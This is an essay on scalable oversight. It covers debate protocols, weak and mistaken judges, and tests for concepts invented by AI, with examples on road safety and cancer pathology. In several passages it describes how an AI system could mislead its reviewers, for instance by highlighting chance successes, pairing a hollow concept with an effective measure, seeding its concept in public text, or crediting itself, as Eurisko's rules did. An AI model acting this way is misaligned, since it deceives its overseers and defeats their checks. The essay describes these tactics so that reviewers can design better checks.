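In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. Suppose a supervisor has sorted 200 reports of an AI system's failures by cause, and 14 of the causes appear in only one report each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will have a cause not yet on the list is 14/200, or 7%.

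A supervisor can estimate the chance that the next report will have a new cause by picking an existing report at random and treating it as the next to arrive. Its cause would be new only if no other report shared it, which is true of 14 reports in 200. This method assumes that future failures will resemble past ones, so it may not apply to a more capable system.

The estimate also assumes that the supervisor recognises a new kind of cause when she sees it. Suppose six reports filed under "misread the instructions" have six different causes that nobody can yet tell apart from ordinary misreading. Sorting them correctly would raise the number of causes seen only once to 20 and the estimate to 10%. A supervisor with fewer concepts can get an even more reassuring result. If she sorts all 200 reports under two broad headings, she has no causes seen only once, so her estimate is zero.

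If 30 of the "misread" reports share one unrecognised cause, sorting them correctly would still leave the estimate at 7%, because that cause appears many times. The estimate covers only kinds that have not yet appeared, so it would not reveal a cause already in the files. To find it, the supervisor could have people from different fields sort the reports separately, then look for headings that they divide differently.

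### A debate before the road reviewer

Debate might expose a gap that the reviewer cannot see alone. Suppose the road reviewer, who does not have the concept of regression to the mean, watches two AI systems argue about whether the warning signs worked. The first says that they did, because accidents at the twenty junctions fell from 240 to 160 while traffic and weather stayed the same. The second says that accidents would have fallen anyway. The first replies that its opponent has named nothing that would make them fall. The reviewer rejected her colleague's memo for the same reason, so at this stage the first debater is winning.

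The second debater then predicts that accidents also fell at the next twenty junctions on last year's list, which got no signs. The reviewer looks them up and finds a fall from 180 to 125, or 31%, compared with 33% at the junctions with signs. The first debater suggests that drivers have become more careful everywhere. The second asks the reviewer to check the national total, which has not changed.

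Finally, it asks her to pick this year's twenty worst junctions and look at the year before. They had 235 accidents this year but only 165 last year. The worst junctions in either year had fewer accidents in the other, and nothing done this year can explain a low number last year. Each check used terms the reviewer already had, so she can see that her explanation fails even though she has no name for the pattern.

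The debate would not have revealed the gap if the authority had put signs at every junction and kept no earlier records, because the second debater would have had nothing to show the reviewer. The debate could also have ended on the wrong question. If the final point had been whether last year's count shows how dangerous a junction is, the reviewer would probably have said yes, because she knew the police had counted correctly.

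Training could also hide the gap. If judges reward debaters who name a familiar cause, the second debater may learn to blame a mild winter. The reviewer would then be right to reject the signs, but for a false reason, and nobody would look further.

### What a better protocol can fix

Some of these failures come from the rules of the debate, and researchers have proposed better rules. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who is wrong about a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Its rule lets one debater overturn the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions, so the other debater can win only with an argument that still holds after those changes.

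It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring a judge's error rate. A judge might be wrong about only 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions, but skilled debaters could steer most debates towards those 100. A reader of the post also asked how anyone could measure the error rate without knowing the right answers. Someone in the discussion suggested giving some questions to more expert teams with more time. This would catch mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but not those caused by a concept the experts also lack.

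*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take impossibly long. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false but not which one to challenge.

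In their protocol, the debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and divides the supporting argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They divide that claim in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what remains.

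The prover gains points by correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors. In the example, suppose only one range contains a factor. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which 90% is off by only 0.1. After another division into ten, the error is about 0.01, so the dishonest prover gains very little.

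Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's gains in this way without using vastly more computation. An honest prover can win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims only slightly change the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even sound ones, to avoid accepting unsound arguments.

However, the proof treats the person's answer in the last round as the truth. If the road reviewer will say that last year's count shows how dangerous a junction is, the estimator does best by predicting that answer, whether or not she is right. So although the protocol protects against flaws that the debaters cannot find, it gives no protection when the judge cannot recognise the flaw.

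Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask what a system could learn from a mistaken evaluator if it had an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs. In an early experiment, people watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that accounted for this mistake could infer that people value grasping, and learn to grasp.

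In one model, an evaluator scores an output by adding up the features she believes it has, each multiplied by how much she values it. Suppose an output has one unit of helpfulness, worth +2, and one unit of a harm that nobody has described, worth −5. Its true value is −3, but an evaluator who never sees the harm scores the output +2. Her scores would be the same if the unseen feature were worth 0 or +5, so without other information, no amount of her feedback can reveal its value, even to a system that knows exactly what she believes.

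Lang and Forré conclude that the method works only if people sometimes notice each bad feature that can occur, though they do not have to notice it every time. A supervisor can therefore try to create situations in which a hidden problem would show, as Grice did when he imagined an illness that changed how a red pillar box looked.

### Experiments with less expert judges

Researchers cannot easily test judges on a concept that nobody has yet, but they can test judges who know less than the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, non-experts chose the correct statement about an unfamiliar technology 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. An AI adviser that argued for only one answer did not help them.

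When researchers instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic, the effect of debate depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Increasing panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Discussion also led some judges to give up correct answers. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority did so 16.5% of the time and gave up wrong answers 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personas, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. A supervisor should therefore record each reviewer's doubts before the group talks.

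How much a critic helps also depends on whether the judge checks the criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes tests of five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, in which a weaker judge decided whether a stronger model's answer was correct. Adding a critic improved judgments in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to report its objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. The road reviewer likewise needed one objection she could check rather than a longer debate.

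Checking can still mislead a judge who does not know what to look for. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 people to judge an AI system's answers about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. After researching the answers online, people became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 oversight experiment in which people with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the assistant. They may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the assistant when they did not. That would raise their scores without helping them catch the assistant's mistakes.

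Agreement among judges is also hard to interpret. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an AI judge was confident but wrong on 83 questions, and a jury of three other language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. A supervisor who waited for the judges to disagree would have missed nearly all of these errors.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a weaker AI judge to stand in for people. It cautions that people supervising a superhuman system might fail in different ways, because the judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data.

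### A judge trained on old text

A more direct test would use a judge that really lacks a concept the experimenters have. Developers have begun to train language models only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. Its modern twin has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on text from the web. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* makes the twin available for controlled comparisons. *GPT-1905* is a smaller model whose training text ends just before Einstein published special relativity.

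Researchers could give the old and modern models pairs of arguments where choosing the better one depends on a later concept, along with equally hard pairs where it does not. Suppose the modern model scores 80% and the old model 55% on the first kind, and they score 75% and 65% on the second. The old model is 10 points worse in general, so the missing concept would account for about 15 points of the 25-point gap on the first kind.

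The same set-up could test the warning signs. Researchers could see whether the old model is less confident when it lacks the concept, whether several old models disagree, and whether a debater who has the concept can help without naming it. They could then explain the concept to the old model and check whether its mistakes disappear.

No published study seems to have done this as of early December 2026. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising later events were to their model and whether it could learn to write simple programs. They also suggested testing whether such models can arrive at later discoveries, but inventing an idea is a different task from judging work that uses it.

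The test would be difficult to run with the available models. Talkie can state some facts from after 1930, including details of the Second World War, because its training text accidentally included modern material. Its developers also used a current Claude model to train the version that holds conversations, so the version without that training would be a better starting point. Errors in scanned books make learning less efficient, and a 13-billion-parameter model may be too weak to judge a scientific argument. If it did badly on both kinds of question, researchers would learn little about missing concepts.

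## How a concept invented by an AI can be tested

Suppose the road authority's AI system now uses its invented "fade score" to advise on every junction in the country, and nobody can say what the score measures. One way to judge the score is to examine where it came from. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) raises the problem of telling a real conceptual leap from a hallucination, and calls for tools that trace the reasoning behind a hypothesis. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) warns that hidden reasoning could increase both false rejections and false acceptances.

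An idea's origin is weak evidence of its worth. Semmelweis, for example, developed an effective hand wash from a mistaken theory about decaying matter. Reviewers can test an AI-invented concept by checking what follows from it. Five such tests follow, each requiring more understanding from the people who run it.

### Predicting outcomes that people can already observe

The least demanding test is to use the concept to predict something the field already measures. For example, the authority picks forty bad junctions and puts up no new signs. The AI system predicts that accidents will fall by a third at the twenty junctions with high fade scores and hardly change at the rest. A year later, a clerk who knows nothing about the score counts the police reports.

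If the prediction is right, the score helps predict future accidents, but the explanation behind it could still be wrong. James Thomson correctly predicted that pressure lowers the freezing point of water, using a theory that wrongly held that engines consume no heat. Ericsson's engine would have failed an equally simple test of how much work it did per pound of coal.

An AI system trained to win approval could pass the test by making many predictions and drawing attention to the few that came true by chance. The reviewer should therefore choose the questions, record every prediction in advance, and check whether last year's accident count predicts the outcomes as well as the new concept does.

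### Changing something without telling the people who measure it

A score that predicts accidents may still be useless for preventing them. In a blind intervention, the tester changes the supposed cause in some places, and the people who record the outcome do not know which. If the fade score implies that signs help only at low-scoring junctions, the authority can draw lots to decide which low-scoring and which high-scoring junctions get signs. The staff who classify the accident reports should not know which junctions were chosen.

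The tester needs to know how to make the change but doesn't need to know why it matters. Animal magnetism failed this test in 1784, when blindfolded patients reacted to what they believed the magnetiser was doing rather than to what he did. The chlorine wash would have passed if a hospital had compared it with a harmless liquid that smelled the same, because chlorine kills bacteria whatever the staff believe. But the result would also have seemed to support Semmelweis's mistaken explanation of why the wash worked.

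A persuasive system could make a useless concept look useful by combining it with a measure that works. It might advise a road authority to "realign the fade" at a junction while resurfacing the road. Accidents would fall because of the new surface, but the invented concept would get the credit. Resurfacing some junctions without the realignment would show whether the realignment made any difference.

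### Teaching people separately, from examples

People can only use a concept themselves if they can recognise it. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could recognise a category that came from an AI system. The system predicted deaths from bowel cancer from microscope images, without being told which features mattered. To find out what the system relied on, the researchers used a second program to sort small squares of tumour images into 200 groups by visual similarity. The group with by far the highest average risk score showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat. The researchers named this pattern the tumour-adipose feature, or TAF.

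Five people studied 50 examples and practised on 50 more images with feedback. They then judged 200 new images, half of which the program had classed as TAF. Each person's answers matched the program's on 87% to 95.5% of the images, where guessing would have given 50%. They did not know the patients' outcomes, but all five had helped write the study, so the same result from outsiders would be stronger evidence.

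High agreement shows that people can learn a concept's boundary, even without a definition, as the grandmasters seem to have done with AlphaZero's moves. N-rays would have failed this test, since Wood's hosts could not tell when his hand was blocking the supposed rays. But agreement doesn't show that the boundary matters. English speakers agree that it sounds odd to call a rent payment "voluntary", and Ryle still drew the wrong conclusion from this.

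Wulczyn and colleagues also closely examined a group that consisted largely of out-of-focus images. People could surely learn to recognise blur, and blur was linked to the system's risk scores in one set of patients, though not clearly in another. A system rewarded for agreement could likewise choose examples that share something obvious but irrelevant, such as a bluish stain. Using test images from a different laboratory would make this harder.

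### Finding the same concept twice

If separately built AI systems arrive at the same concept, it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. The mathematical concept of uniform convergence would have passed a similar test among humans, because Stokes and Seidel reached nearly the same idea by different routes. Many researchers confirmed N-rays, which turned out not to exist, but their confirmations were much less independent.

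At about the same time, pathologists in Germany noticed tumour cells directly touching fat, a feature much like TAF, and described it in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* (2021). *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* reports that another deep-learning system also unexpectedly highlighted fat close to tumour cells. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (Krogue and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar feature, but its tissue came from the same Austrian biobank that Wulczyn and colleagues used, so the result is only partly independent.

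AI systems can also agree because they have read the same text. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes "Bixonimania", an invented disease that first appeared in papers attributed to a nonexistent researcher. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all repeated it, as did human researchers who relied on AI output. A persuasive system could spread its own concept in public text, where other systems could learn it. A fair test needs systems trained on separate data, preferably data from before the concept appeared in print.

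Someone also has to decide whether two concepts are the same. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the AI system's concept, TAF, with the pathologists' concept, direct contact between tumour and fat. They found direct contact in 117 of 175 images with TAF (67%) and in none of 125 images without it. The pathologists' concept therefore looks like a subset of the AI system's.

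### Saving effort on many problems

In 1736 Leonhard Euler showed that nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Someone could check this by trying the bridges in all 5,040 orders, but Euler instead counted the bridges at each piece of land. A walker who passes through a piece of land uses one bridge to arrive and another to leave, so only the start and the end of the walk can have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four pieces of land did. The same count works for any town. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) uses Euler's step as an example of new vocabulary that lets people learn far more for the same effort.

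Cao and Yang turn this idea into a criterion. They measure the length of the shortest solution that a solver can find within a fixed search budget, in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. A useful new concept has to meet two conditions over a family of problems:

- Repaid cost: the bits needed to define the concept, plus the total length of the solutions that use it, come to less than the total length of the solutions without it.
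- New reach: the solver can now solve some problems that were previously beyond its budget.

Suppose a concept takes 200 bits to define and shortens each solution by 12 bits, from 50 to 38.

| Number of problems | Total without the concept | Total with it, including its definition | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 bits | 580 bits | −80 bits |
| 17 | 850 bits | 846 bits | 4 bits |
| 30 | 1,500 bits | 1,340 bits | 160 bits |

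The concept produces a net saving over 30 problems but not over 10. It can also make new problems solvable. There are about 1.1 quadrillion possible strings of 50 bits and 275 billion of 38 bits, so a solver limited to a trillion attempts can try all the shorter strings but only a tiny fraction of the longer ones.

Taken literally, the two conditions do not work well together. Cao and Yang assign an infinite length to any problem the solver cannot solve, so one such problem makes the total length without the concept infinite. A concept that makes every problem in the family solvable then meets the first condition even if its definition takes a million bits. It makes more sense to apply the first condition only to problems that the solver can solve with or without the concept.

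Entropy would easily pass this test, since that one quantity limits the efficiency of every heat engine. Animal magnetism would fail, because its defenders had to add a new assumption whenever a trial went against them.

A system could cheat by choosing problems that suit its concept or by controlling how it is scored. Douglas Lenat's early AI program Eurisko revised its own rules of thumb, including those that judged what was worth pursuing, and some rules ended up assigning credit to themselves. Lenat also concluded that much of the apparent inventiveness of an earlier program, AM, came from its notation, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics. Cao and Yang therefore recommend removing a concept and checking whether performance gets worse. The reviewer, not the system, should pick the problems for this check.

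### Concepts whose problems nobody can state yet

After ten problems, the concept in the table looks like a waste of 80 bits, and the other twenty problems may not exist yet. This is part of what Cao and Yang call the verifier gap. Sometimes people know what would count as success but have to wait to see whether it happens. *NOVA* (2026) contrasts formal proofs, which a program can check almost perfectly, with hypotheses at the frontier of science, which may need years of experiments. The harder case is a concept whose value lies in problems that people cannot state without it. In 1849 nobody could ask how much entropy an engine produced, so nobody could use answers to that question as evidence that the concept of entropy was useful.

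A reviewer can test a new concept if it has consequences that can be stated in existing terms. Entropy had many, including a limit on how much work an engine could get from a pound of coal. Germs helped explain deaths in a clinic, and uniform convergence helped explain how an infinite sum of continuous functions could have jumps. In mathematics, a new definition can shorten the proofs of statements in the old terms, though it cannot make more of them provable. These are famous successes, so they do not show that every useful concept has such consequences early on. But if a concept never has any, a reviewer has no reason to act on it.

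Sometimes the test needs a new instrument. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that AI systems usually choose from experiments and measurements that people have specified, and that a new hypothesis may require one nobody has devised. People can first try a new instrument on things they can check in other ways. In 1609 Galileo showed Venetian senators ships through a telescope about two hours before the ships were visible to the naked eye. When the ships arrived, the senators had a reason to trust the telescope, at least for looking at ships.

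The verifier gap therefore mostly delays testing. A reviewer who discards every concept that has not helped after ten problems will lose some good ones, so Cao and Yang suggest keeping apparently useless concepts in case a use for them appears later. But an AI system can always say that the right problems have not come up yet. The reviewer can store the concept without acting on it and meanwhile judge it by an easily computed stand-in, such as how much it shortens descriptions of existing data. She has to correct that measure when real results arrive, or the system may learn to score well on it without producing useful concepts.

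Some decisions cannot be postponed, such as whether to release an AI system whose safety argument rests on the new concept. For these decisions, a delay in testing the concept is as bad as a failure to test it, and the reviewer should treat the concept as untested.

### Accepting a result, a tool or a standard

How much evidence a concept needs depends on what people want to do with it. They may want to accept a result that depends on it, use it as a tool, or let it change what counts as success.

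| What people accept | Example with tumour cells next to fat | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A result | A doctor uses the AI system's risk score | The score predicts survival in new patients |
| A tool | Pathologists look for the feature and doctors base treatment on it | In addition, people recognise it reliably, and treatment based on it helps patients |
| A standard | A regulator approves a drug because it reduces the feature | In addition, trials show that reducing the feature helps patients live longer |

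Accepting the risk score is black-box acceptance. Wulczyn and colleagues tested it on 1,239 patients and then on 738 more recent ones. Given one patient who died of the cancer within five years and one who did not, the system scored the first as riskier about 70% of the time. Facts that doctors already recorded, such as the tumour's stage and grade, explained only 18% of the variation in the scores, so the system was not just repeating them. But all the patients came from one Austrian medical centre, so other hospitals should check the score on their own patients before using it.

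TAF has worked fairly well as a tool. The amount of TAF in a tumour predicted survival almost as accurately as the whole system did. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) found in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* that pathologists could learn to score it consistently, and that their scores separated patients by risk in an independent dataset.

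But the AI system's concept may be too broad. In their 2024 study, Reitsam and colleagues also examined 138 cancers with no direct contact between tumour and fat. About a third showed TAF, and these patients did not do significantly worse than the rest. With only about 45 such patients, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that the pathologists' narrower concept is better.

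Substantial evidence now links direct contact between tumour and fat cells to worse survival. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined seven groups totalling 5,932 patients. Those with direct contact died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for other risk factors. This supports using contact to estimate risk, but not yet to choose a treatment. All the studies used data from past patients. In one, chemotherapy appeared to help more when there was direct contact, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

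Suppose a company has a drug that reduces contact between tumour and fat, and asks a regulator to count this reduction as success. People accepted the concept because it predicted survival, but the company would now use it instead of survival to judge the drug. The FDA, the US drug regulator, requires extensive evidence, usually including clinical trials, before a marker can stand in for a benefit to patients. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) calls for a clear mechanism and strong evidence that changing the marker predicts a specific benefit.

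A link between contact and death is not enough, because the drug might shrink the fat and leave the cancer just as dangerous. According to a presentation from ISCTM, a society for clinical trial methods, a disease can also act through other pathways, and a drug can have effects the marker does not capture.

In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, which the agency considered "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. IFP, a US think tank, notes that several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. People knew this only because those trials had also measured patients' mental abilities. Anyone who adopts a new standard should therefore keep using the old one as well, so that people can find out if the new one is wrong.

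### Concepts that carry values

People may have reason not to adopt a concept even if it predicts well. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied how judges decide whom to jail before trial. An algorithm that saw only defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. People then compared artificial faces that the algorithm rated differently and described the differences. Their descriptions yielded two features, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", that helped predict the decisions and were new even to experts.

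These features pass a prediction test, but they predict what judges decide, not whether a defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date. A court could use them to warn judges about a bias, but using them as reasons to jail people would be perverse. Even if grooming did predict crime, citizens could reasonably refuse to let it affect anyone's freedom.

Using medical categories also involves value judgments. According to *AI-driven reclassification of multiple sclerosis progression* (2025), the traditional types of multiple sclerosis affect who can join drug trials and get approved treatments. *Identifying multiple sclerosis subtypes using unsupervised machine learning and MRI data* (2021) proposes three new types based on brain scans. The study used scans from 6,322 patients to define the types and scans from another 3,068 to check them. Patients with one of the types had the most relapses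 and responded to treatment in some trials. If insurers covered treatment only for that group, other patients could lose a drug that helps them a little. The scans can help predict who will benefit, but people would still have to decide how small a benefit is worth paying for.

Suppose that giving chemotherapy to 100 more bowel cancer patients with tumour–fat contact would save five lives and leave 20 people with lasting nerve damage. Two doctors could agree on both numbers and still disagree about whether contact should count as "high risk". If an AI system proposes the category, its developers should state this trade-off openly so that patients and the public can debate it.

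### Whether anyone has to understand it

Carter thinks some loss of human understanding may be inevitable if AI systems are to make real breakthroughs. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over about 70 years, although scientists still do not fully know how it works. On this view, refusing an effective treatment until somebody can explain it would let people die for the sake of curiosity. But Carter points out that metformin came from a long series of human experiments, and that laboratories, clinics and regulators must understand an AI system's findings well enough to use them.

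In *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) want people to inspect and endorse what an AI system has implicitly learned. They propose that the system set out its reasoning as separate claims, each with its evidence and limits, and that a record show who has checked them. A senior programmer could then see why an AI assistant prefers one design, and could reject a rule based on outdated practice. They do not think other AI systems can replace this human check, because an error learned in training can appear in every answer and pass every self-review.

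The person who endorses a claim may lack the concept needed to judge it. The road reviewer would have endorsed the claim that the signs worked, and her name in the record would have reassured later readers. Jedlička warns that people may dismiss sound AI theories as nonsense for a similar reason, and recalls that scientists long overlooked Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance. Requiring someone to understand and approve every concept would therefore block some good ideas without stopping all the bad ones.

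How well people need to understand a concept should depend on what they use it for. A doctor can use a risk score without knowing why it works, as long as someone keeps comparing it with how long patients live. If a concept becomes the standard for judging results, someone has to understand it well enough to say what would show that it was failing. It is easy to tell whether the diabetes drug metformin is failing, even without knowing how it works, because doctors can measure a patient's blood sugar.
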